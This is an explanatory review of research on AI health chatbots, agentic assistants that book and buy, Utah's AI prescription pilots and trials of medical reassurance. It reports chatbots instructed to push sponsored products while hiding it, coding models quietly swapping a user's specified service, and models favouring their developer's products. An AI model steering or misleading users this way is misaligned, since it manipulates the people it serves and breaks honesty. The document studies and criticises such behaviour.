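Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on the rest, using the chatbot cut prescriptions by about 27 percentage points and raised testing by about 16 percentage points. These effects are very large for what was usually a single exchange of messages. They were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, which suggests that patients repeated the chatbot's advice to them.

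The trial shows how an assistant could reduce one kind of unneeded care while adding another. Overprescribing is well documented in China, where hospitals depend heavily on income from drugs, so many of the prescriptions avoided were probably unneeded. But Chen and colleagues could not tell which prescriptions and tests the patients had needed. Patients who received the offer were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though this could be due to chance. In the following months the effect on prescriptions faded, while a smaller increase in testing (1.6 points) remained.

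Everyone in the trial had already booked a visit, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people more or less likely to go to hospital. The offer didn't noticeably change whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered. The effect would probably be different in a country where doctors prescribe less and patients already use chatbots. Nearly half of these patients were farmers, and few had probably used AI much.

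### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the normal upper limit. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and too much of it causes bromism, a form of poisoning whose symptoms include psychosis.

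As he recovered, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to try eliminating chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was well without medication two weeks after he left.

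The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, but they suspect that it mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other context, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, under which its products are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

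This case shows that a person can poison himself after a conversation with a chatbot, and it gives doctors a reason to ask patients what they have read. A single case can't show how often this happens, and journalists would have a true and alarming story even if only one person in ten million did the same. It also can't show whether ChatGPT was the deciding cause. The man distilled his own water and ate such a restricted diet that he was short of several vitamins, so he might have found bromide, or some other hazard, without AI.

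As far as anyone can tell, the case also has little to do with health anxiety. The man wanted to test a theory about nutrition, not check a symptom or get reassurance, so a chatbot that was perfectly calibrated about symptoms might still have failed him. He needed to be asked why he wanted to replace chloride at all, which the chatbot did not ask when the doctors tested it themselves.

### How accurate AI is about supplements

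People buy supplements much more often than sodium bromide. Nutrition and exercise was the most popular health topic in the Gallup survey, raised by 59% of recent users. A team at the University of Tokyo tested AI on the 30 best-selling supplements in Japan, asking whether each one works against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. Two physicians used the evidence to rate each of the 180 combinations as effective, uncertain or not effective, then rated the AI's answers on the same scale.

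In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues tested Microsoft Copilot's answers about supplements between July and September 2023. The answers agreed with the evidence only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on which of three modes they used. The errors would mostly have encouraged people to buy supplements. Physicians considered only three of the 180 combinations of supplement and condition effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Copilot endorsed the supplement in 220 of its 540 answers, and at most nine of those endorsements, three in each mode, can have been right.

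ChatGPT did better in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, for which Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 and to GPT-4o in September 2024. GPT-4 was 55.6% accurate and GPT-4o 58.9%, and only about one answer in ten endorsed the supplement. If the physicians rated the evidence as they had for Copilot, at least 53 of GPT-4o's 74 errors came from confusing "uncertain" with "not effective", which is less likely than a mistaken endorsement to lead someone to buy a useless product.

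Cautious answers can still make a remedy sound worth trying. The two models used phrases such as "may help" in 82.5% of their answers. When asked about garlic and obesity, ChatGPT said garlic might have some effect, then listed ways it could speed up metabolism, reduce appetite and prevent fat storage. It recommended a balanced diet and talking to a professional only at the end. Someone who hopes garlic will work could easily read this as a reason to try it.

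Copilot ran on GPT-4, and the researchers questioned both in the same months, yet Copilot endorsed supplements in 41% of its answers and GPT-4 in 11%. The most obvious difference is that Copilot searched the web. Of the 3,081 links it cited, 72.7% led to unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical sites, but also shops and social media. Microsoft's instructions to the model may also have contributed. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may be much better at picking out reliable sources. But many chatbots now search the web, and people who sell supplements write a great deal of what they find there.

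## Assistants that can book, prescribe and buy

Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that garlic will help her lose weight still has to find the capsules and pay for them. Agentic assistants can make the purchase for her, and some can also book an appointment or renew a prescription. Bad advice could then lead to unneeded treatment more often, because fewer people would lose interest before acting on it. These assistants could also get a sick person to a doctor sooner, and one that can read her records may detect a danger she would miss in a shop.

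### What the assistants can do

Amazon offers an assistant called Health AI in the app of One Medical, its primary care business. The assistant reads a member's medical records, explains test results, answers questions about symptoms and suggests a level of care. It can then book a video call or a visit, often for the same or next day. It also helps members renew prescriptions, which they can choose to fill at Amazon Pharmacy. If a question needs clinical judgement, it offers to connect the member to a clinician.

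Such an assistant would let the woman with the headache book a nine o'clock appointment on the same screen, within a minute of reading about tumours. If the headache has gone by breakfast, she may still go, because she would now have to cancel. If the headache is the first sign of a brain bleed, nine o'clock is too late, and the assistant needs to send her to hospital instead of offering her an appointment.

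Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects, and can do so proactively. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots are not health products, but a user who connects an account at an online pharmacy or supplement shop presumably lets a Dot order from it. She gives that permission when she connects the account, possibly months before she has a headache.

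OpenAI therefore has one product, ChatGPT Health, that can read a user's medical records and wearable data, and another that can spend her money. An agent with both abilities could find a low iron result and order iron tablets, which would help if she needed them. But if ChatGPT misread the data, as it did when it gave Geoffrey Fowler an F for heart health, the agent could buy her a treatment she didn't need.

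Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, examined what companies had published about their assistants by July 2026. Together, the products link answers to medical records, wearables, clinicians, appointments, prescriptions, pharmacies and recommendations of health products. The paper argues that researchers should evaluate the whole arrangement, not only the text of the answer. Suppose two chatbots both suggest that a user discuss her symptoms with a clinician, but one also shows a button that books the company's own clinic, fills in the form from the conversation, and leaves her to find any other clinic herself. A triage audit would give both chatbots the same score, though the one with the button is surely more likely to result in a visit.

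### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The most detailed public figures on an AI that takes medical actions come from Utah. American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive some of its rules for companies testing new technology. Doctronic, a New York startup, began using AI to renew prescriptions under such a waiver around the start of 2026.

The patient confirms that she is in Utah, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the system then verifies her prescription history through a national network and screens for allergies, drug interactions and reasons she shouldn't take the drug. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy, or connects her to a physician if anything looks wrong.

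Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a human clinician must have issued the original prescription, and that the list of permitted drugs excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Most of the permitted drugs are for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and are not what a frightened person asks for, so the pilot is better evidence about handing medical decisions to an AI than about health anxiety.

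Doctronic reduces human review in stages. Its physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have been sent. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also planned to check a random 10% of later renewals. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, so the early stage lasted longer than the launch publicity might have suggested.

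In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in every 100 cases, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a physician would not have approved. Some of those physicians may only have wanted a blood test first, so a disagreement doesn't mean that the drug would have done harm. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, for reasons such as needing new laboratory tests.

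Doctronic has also quoted higher rates of agreement, 99.2% at the launch and 97% more recently. The 91% is more informative than the launch figure because it comes from the pilot's own published results, but Doctronic's physicians did the reviewing in both cases. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's results.

In October the radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of that report, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, or about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the 72%, so the two figures probably count different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the patient gave up or the drug wasn't on the list.

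The same data include 13 renewals in which two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That would be 6.5% of the renewals they reviewed if the total was 200, or about 2% if it was 600. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but a few hundred renewals are too few to rule out rare ones.

### Whether a renewal needs a visit

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 objecting to the pilot, which they had learned about from the news. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and to check that the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

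Unneeded treatment includes drugs that someone no longer needs, even if anxiety played no part. A woman might start tablets for high blood pressure, lose a lot of weight, and keep renewing a prescription that a doctor would now reduce. Someone might notice this at a six-monthly visit but miss it in a renewal that takes a few minutes.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce responds that ordinary renewals often don't work like that either. Many clinics, it says, put refill requests in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review, though it admits that good national data on the depth of those reviews are scarce. If this description is right, the board should compare the AI with a tired doctor clearing a queue rather than with a proper consultation, as it does now, and the AI might well do better.

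The rate at which physicians agree with the AI doesn't show whether renewals were needed. A physician who renews out of habit will agree with an AI that does the same, and this will count as a success even if the patient should have stopped the drug. To measure unneeded treatment, the reviewers would have to judge whether each patient still benefited from the medicine. They would also have to count the people who ran out of tablets because they couldn't get an appointment, since the pilot is meant to reduce that harm.

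### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI to issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health announced the pilot, as ABC News reports in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The pilot covers acne, costs patients from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

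Issuing a new prescription is a larger step than renewing one. When Doctronic's system renews a drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and judged the drug suitable. Nolla's system has to make both decisions, including whether the patient needs a prescription at all, which is the point where most unneeded treatment begins.

Starting with acne is cautious, because the patient can see it and it is rarely dangerous. But it is hard to define when acne needs treatment. A few spots that would clear up in a month can make a teenager miserable, and relieving that misery is a real benefit. Two doctors could reasonably disagree about whether such a patient needs a prescription, so the physicians who review Nolla's work may find it easier to spot an unsafe prescription than an unnecessary one.

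The state's contract lasts 12 months from the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. That gives Nolla more reason to avoid harmful prescriptions than useless ones, because a patient who buys a cream she didn't need will seldom have a harm to sue over.

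Doctronic's terms are looser. According to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, they cap damages and require individual arbitration, though Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance. Legion and August AI also have pilots in Utah. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

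### How well a chatbot can sell

A company that earns money when users buy something could instruct its assistant to encourage purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works, using books rather than medicines. In January and February 2026, they had 2,012 American readers of e-books each choose one title from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

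Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The last column below shows the researchers' score for how accurately people identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
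| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. All five models followed the instruction about equally well, so switching between them doesn't protect a user. The company that writes the instructions has far more control over this persuasion than the company that trains the model, although they are often the same company.

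Labels had little effect, and the 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a true reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is a little weaker because the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. But even with a 12-point reduction, about half of the participants would still have picked a sponsored book after being told that the chatbot would promote some of them.

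The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by playing down the others, which they gave caveats and short, flat descriptions. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more, but the researchers didn't vary the tactic, so it may not have been the cause. The same tactic could easily be used in health. For a minor complaint, the main alternative to a remedy is to wait, and nobody pays to promote waiting. Without saying anything false, an assistant could describe rest in one dull sentence and a supplement in a warm paragraph.

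However, the experiment leaves a large gap as evidence about unneeded treatment, because every participant had to choose a book. It measured which product people picked, not whether they would have bought anything. The closest it came to testing that was an offer to swap the chosen book for a dollar in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Persuasion changed which book people chose but did not make them noticeably keener to have it. If the same were true of health products, an assistant might sell the woman an expensive magnesium supplement instead of a cheap one, which would cost her more without adding any treatment.

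Worry about their health could make people easier or harder to persuade. Most readers know what kind of novel they like, but few can tell whether a supplement works, and a frightened person may want to believe that it does. But she may also be more careful with something she will swallow. Salvi and colleagues list health among the subjects that still need testing.

Users may be able to protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that recommended sponsored options about half the time, and a short request for such a table removed the effect in all of them. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs a policy response. Users also have to think of asking. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot in the book experiment noticed any steering, so most would have seen no reason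 to ask.

Advertising researchers are trying to make promotions fit more naturally into answers. In an example from *PILA* (2026), a user asks for an explanation of "liver qi stagnation", a concept in traditional Chinese medicine. The advertiser sells Liverite, a supplement it describes as a natural detoxifier. An older method switches abruptly from the explanation to the product, while the new one makes a smooth transition. The user had not asked for a remedy, but the answer could leave an anxious reader worried about a liver problem and considering a supplement for it. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) discusses banner advertisements, a more familiar alternative that people have had decades to learn to ignore.

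### Whether health assistants steer people now

There is no good evidence that assistants steer users toward products for commercial reasons. Wójcik and colleagues searched for it in July 2026 and found two studies of commercial content in chatbots' health answers, neither of which showed systematic steering. One found that a model kept choosing branded medicines but did not test why. The other found that a model's answers about GLP-1 drugs, a class used for diabetes and weight loss, were more objective and less commercial than ordinary search results. That study covered only 17 questions and one family of models, but it is a reminder that the search results people used before are full of advertising.

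Evidence from outside health is mixed. In an audit of models that write computer code, some quietly replaced the service a user had specified with a different one. When models ranked competing AI products, they placed those of their own developer slightly higher than independent tests justified, by about 0.2 positions. A study of Amazon's marketplaces found almost no favouring of its own products. The closest parallel to an assistant that books its owner's clinic comes from American medicine and doesn't involve AI. When hospitals and physicians' practices merge, patients' referrals tend to change, and so does spending.

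Wójcik and colleagues did not search every database, and a company could change its assistant's instructions the day after a study ended. They also make the fair point that a link between an assistant and its owner's pharmacy is not wrong in itself. A patient may be better off if one organisation holds her records, sees her and fills her prescriptions.

### Advertising near health questions

OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and it began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Health companies have since been working out whether they can take part. *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* (Horst, 2026) reports July 2026 guidance from the advertising platform StackAdapt that OpenAI may now consider some health campaigns case by case. These include campaigns for hospitals and urgent care, health insurance, disease awareness, dental and vision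 care, and consumer medical devices. At the time, OpenAI still prohibited several other kinds of health advertising and had not yet added the change to its published policies.

Disease awareness is the category most obviously relevant to health anxiety. An advertisement that lists the early signs of a cancer may send someone to a doctor in time, but it may also make healthy people worry, as news about illness can. Urgent care is a close second, because someone who has just read about brain tumours is a likely customer for a clinic that is open that night.

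Rules can restrict who may advertise or which conversations may carry advertisements. A shoe company's banner beside a question about chest pain is in poor taste but harmless, while an urgent care chain's banner could prompt a visit, whether or not it is needed. Some companies instead set limits for their health products. Wójcik and colleagues cite one provider's statement that it does not use information from its dedicated health environment for advertising. That may not help someone who types the same question into an ordinary chatbot, as most people do.

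Utah's contract with Nolla allows advertisements within a service that can also write prescriptions. The company may advertise a specific product to a Utah user only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie behind it, and it may not sell users' data. These conditions are stricter than those most shops face, but the advertising rules rely on disclosure, which had little effect in the book experiment once the chatbot itself was arguing for the product.

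Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advertising and large language models* that open or subtle advertising could influence which clinicians, tests and treatments patients choose. The article is a short comment by clinicians in an eye journal and contains no new data.

### From a recommendation to a purchase

An assistant that makes buying easier could increase needless purchases even without advertising. Suppose 1,000 people ask about complaints that will clear up without treatment, and the assistant tells 450 of them to take something. All the figures in this example are assumptions, including the shares of people who act on the advice.

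| | Has to go to a shop | Can buy with one tap |
|---|---|---|
| People with a complaint that will clear up | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Told to treat it | 450 | 450 |
| Share of those who act | 20% | 50% |
| Needless purchases | 90 | 225 |

The advice is the same in both columns, so the 135 extra purchases come from the button. An agent with standing permission to buy whatever it recommended could order all 450 recommended items.

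The figure of 450 is plausible, because several models in the *CARE-BENCH* audit recommended unwarranted care about that often, though mostly appointments. The 20% and the 50% are guesses. People have abandoned purchases over smaller obstacles than a walk to the chemist, but researchers would have to measure how much difference one-tap buying makes to someone with a headache. The example also treats every purchase as needless, though a painkiller can be worth buying for a headache that would have gone by morning anyway.

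Better advice could cancel the effect, but with one-tap buying, the assistant would have to cut its recommendations from 450 to 180 to bring needless purchases back to 90. A developer that adds a purchase button without changing the assistant's advice should therefore expect more needless treatment, even if every audit of the text gives the same result as before.

The button also helps people who need a remedy. If 100 such users were added to the example and the assistant recommended a remedy to 90 of them, then at the same rates 18 would buy it in a shop, or 45 with a tap. The button would increase both needed and needless purchases, but the ratio would stay at five needless purchases for every needed one.

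That changes if people who are ill try harder. Suppose 40% of those who need the remedy would make the trip, compared with 20% of the others. The shop would then sell 36 needed remedies and 90 needless ones, a ratio of one to 2.5. If half of each group buys with one tap, the ratio is one to five. The trip would therefore act as crude triage, because it would put off the people with the mildest complaints. It also takes time, and a headache can pass before someone reaches the shop.

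None of this research provides direct evidence that an agent has caused unneeded treatment. Doctronic's figures concern drugs that a clinician had already prescribed, and Salvi and colleagues' participants were choosing novels. The Sichuan trial found that a chatbot's advice changed prescriptions and tests, but a doctor still ordered them. Wójcik and colleagues suggest comparing assistants that give the same content but make different actions easy. In a strong version of that study, researchers would show two randomly assigned groups the same answers, add a purchase button for one group, and ask clinicians who didn't know which group was which to judge what people had bought.

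### What an agent could prevent

An agent could also stop purchases that a supermarket would allow. Suppose the woman with the headache takes an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation. Ibuprofen would raise her risk of serious bleeding, but she could still buy it at a self-service till. An agent with access to her prescriptions could refuse to buy it and suggest paracetamol instead. If it could also see that she bought a cold remedy last week, it could warn her that the remedy already contains paracetamol and that she shouldn't take both.

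The parts for this already exist. Doctronic checks for drug interactions and allergies before it renews a prescription, and Amazon's assistant uses a member's records and current medicines when it answers.

Checks like these could make buying safer overall, even if people bought more. Suppose one in ten of the purchases in the earlier example would be dangerous for the buyer. The 90 shop purchases would include nine dangerous ones. The 225 attempts to buy with a tap would include 22 or 23, but an agent that caught 90% of those would let through only about two. Dangerous purchases would fall by three-quarters, although needless purchases would still more than double, to about 205. The agent would have to catch 60% of the dangerous purchases to match the shop, and more if an attentive pharmacist there also caught some.

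The checks depend on the data available to the agent. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found nothing in Doctronic's public materials to show that its system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes, yet some drugs on its list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An agent that buys remedies would have similar gaps in its data. It would have a record of the ibuprofen it ordered in March but not of the packet its user borrowed from her sister.

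A safety check also doesn't show whether she needs the product. If the magnesium supplement is safe with everything she takes and she has none at home, the agent would find no problem and place the order.

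## Clinical trials of reassurance

An AI agent that could book brain scans might book one only to reassure its user. Doctors often order tests for the same reason, and randomised trials have measured whether the reassurance lasts.

### Worry after a normal test

*Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) pooled 14 trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to have a serious cause. In each trial, some patients had a test at the start while the others received usual care or went straight to treatment. Eight trials concerned indigestion, and most of these used endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. Three concerned X-rays for back pain, and one each concerned chest pain, palpitations and headache.

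Testing had no clear lasting effect on patients' worry that they were seriously ill. More than three months later, the odds of being worried were 13% lower among those who had the test, but the data fit anything from 45% lower to 39% higher. Symptoms lasted just as long in both groups.

None of the indigestion trials measured worry about illness, and the long-term finding about worry comes from only 326 of the 3,828 patients, all in the other trials. A modest lasting benefit is therefore still possible.

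The palpitations trial is the most relevant to smartwatches. Dutch researchers gave about half of 244 patients a portable heart recorder. Six months later, anxiety scores on a standard questionnaire had fallen by 4.0 points in the usual-care group but by only 1.1 points in the recorder group. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that monitoring can slow the decline in anxiety.

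After excluding two trials with very different results, Rolfe and Burton found that testing slightly reduced later visits to primary care. Doctors would have to test 16 people with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to prevent one visit. Most tests cost more than a visit, so preventing these visits would not save enough to pay for the tests.

But a test that fails to reassure may still be worth doing. In one trial of older patients with indigestion, doctors found eight cancers in 363 endoscopies, or about one in 45. Rolfe and Burton did not try to work out how likely disease must be before a test is justified.

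Patients may value a test because it relieves their worry at first. Observational studies cited in the review suggest that worry can return within hours of a normal result, long before most trials measure it. In one of the back pain trials, patients said they would pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, although having one made no measurable difference to their worry.

### Brain scans for chronic headache

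Howard and colleagues' 2005 headache trial is a partial exception. It took place at a London headache clinic and included 150 people who had had headaches on at least 15 days a month for more than six months. None had a medical reason for a scan, and the researchers randomly chose 76 to be offered one. Everyone received an explanation of their symptoms and a doctor's assurance that nothing serious was wrong, so the trial tested what a scan adds to a good consultation.

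Three months later, the patients offered a scan were less worried about a serious cause, but the difference had disappeared after a year. Rolfe and Burton's short-term figure for worry includes only the back pain and chest pain trials, not this three-month result, so their review may understate how well a scan can briefly reassure people.

Among the 66 patients who scored high for anxiety or depression, care over the year also cost £465 less for those offered a scan, though the true saving could have been anywhere from about £100 to £1,000. In the *Headaches Evidence tables* of a clinical guideline, which cover patients at all levels of distress, one of 68 patients offered a scan saw a neurologist during the year, compared with 17 of 69 in the other group. Nearly everyone in both groups saw a GP.

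The scan may therefore have reassured the doctors for longer than it reassured the patients. A GP with a normal scan on file has less reason to refer the patient to a neurologist. But some of the distressed patients might have benefited from the care they went without. Only one patient offered a scan saw a psychiatrist or therapist, compared with eight in the other group.

The trial also shows that withholding a test is hard, since a third of the distressed patients who were not offered a scan had one elsewhere within the year. Only 64% of all patients answered the questionnaires at one year, so the long-term result on worry is less certain.

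Scans can also find harmless abnormalities, as they did in two patients in the London trial. *Why do GPs with a special interest in headache investigate headache presentations* describes 14 GPs who sent 30% of their headache patients for investigation, mainly for reassurance. The scans found something clinically important in 1.9% of those patients and something irrelevant in 3.7%. If the woman with the headache had a scan that showed a harmless cyst, she would have something new to look up on her phone.

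### Comfort and explanation

Doctors can also reassure patients by what they say, and researchers distinguish two ways of doing this. Emotional reassurance, usually called affective, consists of warmth, sympathy and general statements such as "you're fine". In cognitive reassurance, the doctor explains the symptom and gives the patient a plan for what to do if it changes.

In an influential theory, Coia and Morley predict that comfort works quickly but wears off, because the patient has learned nothing that would help her interpret the pain when it returns and the doctor isn't there. They also argue that comfort can get in the way of explanation, because a patient who already feels better has little reason to listen closely.

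*Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) found some support for this in 16 observational studies. Explanation was associated with greater satisfaction or less concern straight after the consultation in eight studies, improved symptoms later in seven, and less use of health care in three. The results for comfort were mixed, and in three of the better studies it was associated with worse symptoms or slower improvement. This may be because doctors offer more comfort to patients who are doing badly, although two of those three studies adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start.

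Only one of the 16 studies was about back pain, and a later one makes the findings harder to interpret. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 318 people who had seen a GP about back pain, 142 of whom replied again after three months. General statements that all would be well were linked to slightly *less* pain at three months. Among patients with several psychological risk factors, such as low mood and fear of movement, these statements were also linked to more depression, but that link disappeared when the researchers estimated the missing answers. The results for explanation are unusable because the paper links it to less pain in one place and more pain in another.

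Trials provide better evidence that explanation helps. *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance* (2015) pooled 14 trials with 4,872 patients who had recent back pain. Education reduced fear and worry by 0.21 standard deviations in the short term and 0.15 in the long term. The long-term effect is small, enough to move a typical patient from the 50th percentile for reassurance to about the 56th. Educating 17 patients prevented one visit for back pain, whereas Rolfe and Burton estimated that it takes 26 X-rays to prevent one. Education also can't reveal a harmless abnormality, as an X-ray can.

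Education from physicians reassured patients more than education from nurses or physiotherapists, so the same words may not work equally well from a chatbot. A physical examination can also help reassure people. In *‘The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had’*, a study of European patients with respiratory infections, a British patient described feeling better as soon as the GP had listened to their chest and explained the symptoms. A chatbot can offer only the explanation. This patient preferred an examination to tests, but most of the patients interviewed did not.

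### Explaining a normal result in advance

Doctors usually explain a normal result after the test, when a patient may have spent weeks convinced that something is wrong. In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance* (2007), Petrie, Müller and colleagues tried explaining it beforehand. They recruited 92 people with chest pain who were about to have an exercise stress test at a hospital in Auckland, New Zealand. One group received the usual practical instructions. The second also read a pamphlet about what a normal result would mean and what else could cause chest pain. The third read the pamphlet and briefly discussed it with a health psychologist.

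The psychologist explained that a normal result would put their risk of heart disease as low as anyone else's. She or he added that pain from another cause is still real pain. The researchers then excluded the 15 people whose tests were abnormal and compared the rest:

| Outcome | Usual instructions | Pamphlet | Pamphlet and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured straight after the test | 50% | 44% | 65% |
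| Reassured one month later | 35% | 40% | 69% |
| Still had chest pain at one month | 36% | 28% | 17% |
| Taking heart drugs at one month | 25% | 8% | 4% |

Reassurance faded in the group given the usual instructions but not in the group that had the discussion. "Reassured" here means scoring above the whole trial's median, so the 69% were more reassured than the typical participant but not necessarily free of worry. With only about 25 people in each group, the difference in heart drugs could be due to chance. Petrie and colleagues call the trial a proof of principle that needs repeating with more people.

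A British trial did not reproduce the benefit of the discussion. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results* (Hicks, Cocks and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar pamphlet with 120 people at a Manchester chest pain clinic. Everyone received the pamphlet, and a nurse also discussed it with half of them. One month later, the two groups scored almost the same for reassurance (34.2 out of 50 with the discussion and 33.7 without it). Hicks and colleagues concluded that a larger trial of the discussion would not be worthwhile in the UK.

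Everyone in Manchester received the pamphlet, so this result does not show that advance explanation is useless. The trial also included people who turned out to have heart disease, and more than half of the patients had to come back for further tests before they got a diagnosis. The discussion may have come too early for them. Still, the pamphlet can't have had a large effect, because both Manchester groups scored about the same as the Auckland patients who had received only the usual instructions (34.4).

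Reassurance can also last too long. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports on interviews with people who developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test. They had trusted the result and called it an "all clear", although the screening materials told them to watch for symptoms between tests. The study included only people who later had cancer, so it can't show how often this happens. The Auckland pamphlet addressed this problem in a section on what to do if the pain continued after a normal test.

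### What therapists do when patients ask

Therapists who treat severe health anxiety aim to reduce patients' need for reassurance. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) tries to change the frightening interpretation of a symptom and the habits that follow from it. A central method is exposure with response prevention, in which patients deliberately face what frightens them and avoid doing anything that would bring quick relief. For example, a woman who is afraid to read about cancer might read an article about it without checking her body afterwards or asking her husband whether she is all right.

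If a patient practising going without reassurance asks her therapist whether she has cancer, a bare "no, you don't have cancer" would work against the exercise. The therapist might instead ask how long the last reassuring answer helped, or suggest that she wait and see what happens to the fear. The therapist can still discuss symptoms and explain once what anxiety does to the body. A new or changed symptom still needs a medical assessment.

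The CHAMP trial, described in a protocol by Tyrer, Cooper and colleagues (2011), tested CBT on patients in hospital clinics. Its researchers included Paul Salkovskis, who helped develop the theory that reassurance maintains health anxiety. Patients at heart, lung, hormone, digestive and neurology clinics could join if they scored at least 20 out of 42 on a health anxiety questionnaire (*Impact of personality status on the outcomes and cost of cognitive–behavioural therapy*). The researchers randomly assigned them to standard care or to five to ten sessions of CBT.

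The therapists in CHAMP had no experience of the treatment before they were trained for the trial. *Cognitive behaviour therapy for non-cardiac pain in the chest (COPIC)*, which describes a later trial of a similar treatment, reports that the CHAMP therapy nevertheless produced a lasting reduction in symptoms and that nurses delivered it better than other professionals did. CHAMP's patients were attending medical clinics and many will have had a physical illness as well, so the trial is important evidence that therapists can treat excessive worry even in people who are physically ill.

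In a Swedish trial, 102 people received CBT over the internet with a therapist's guidance and another 102 received it face to face. *Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory* reports that both groups had the same explanations, exercises and worksheets. The trial shows that people can follow the whole treatment online, including the instruction to give up quick relief. It can't show how they would have done without therapy, because everyone received it.

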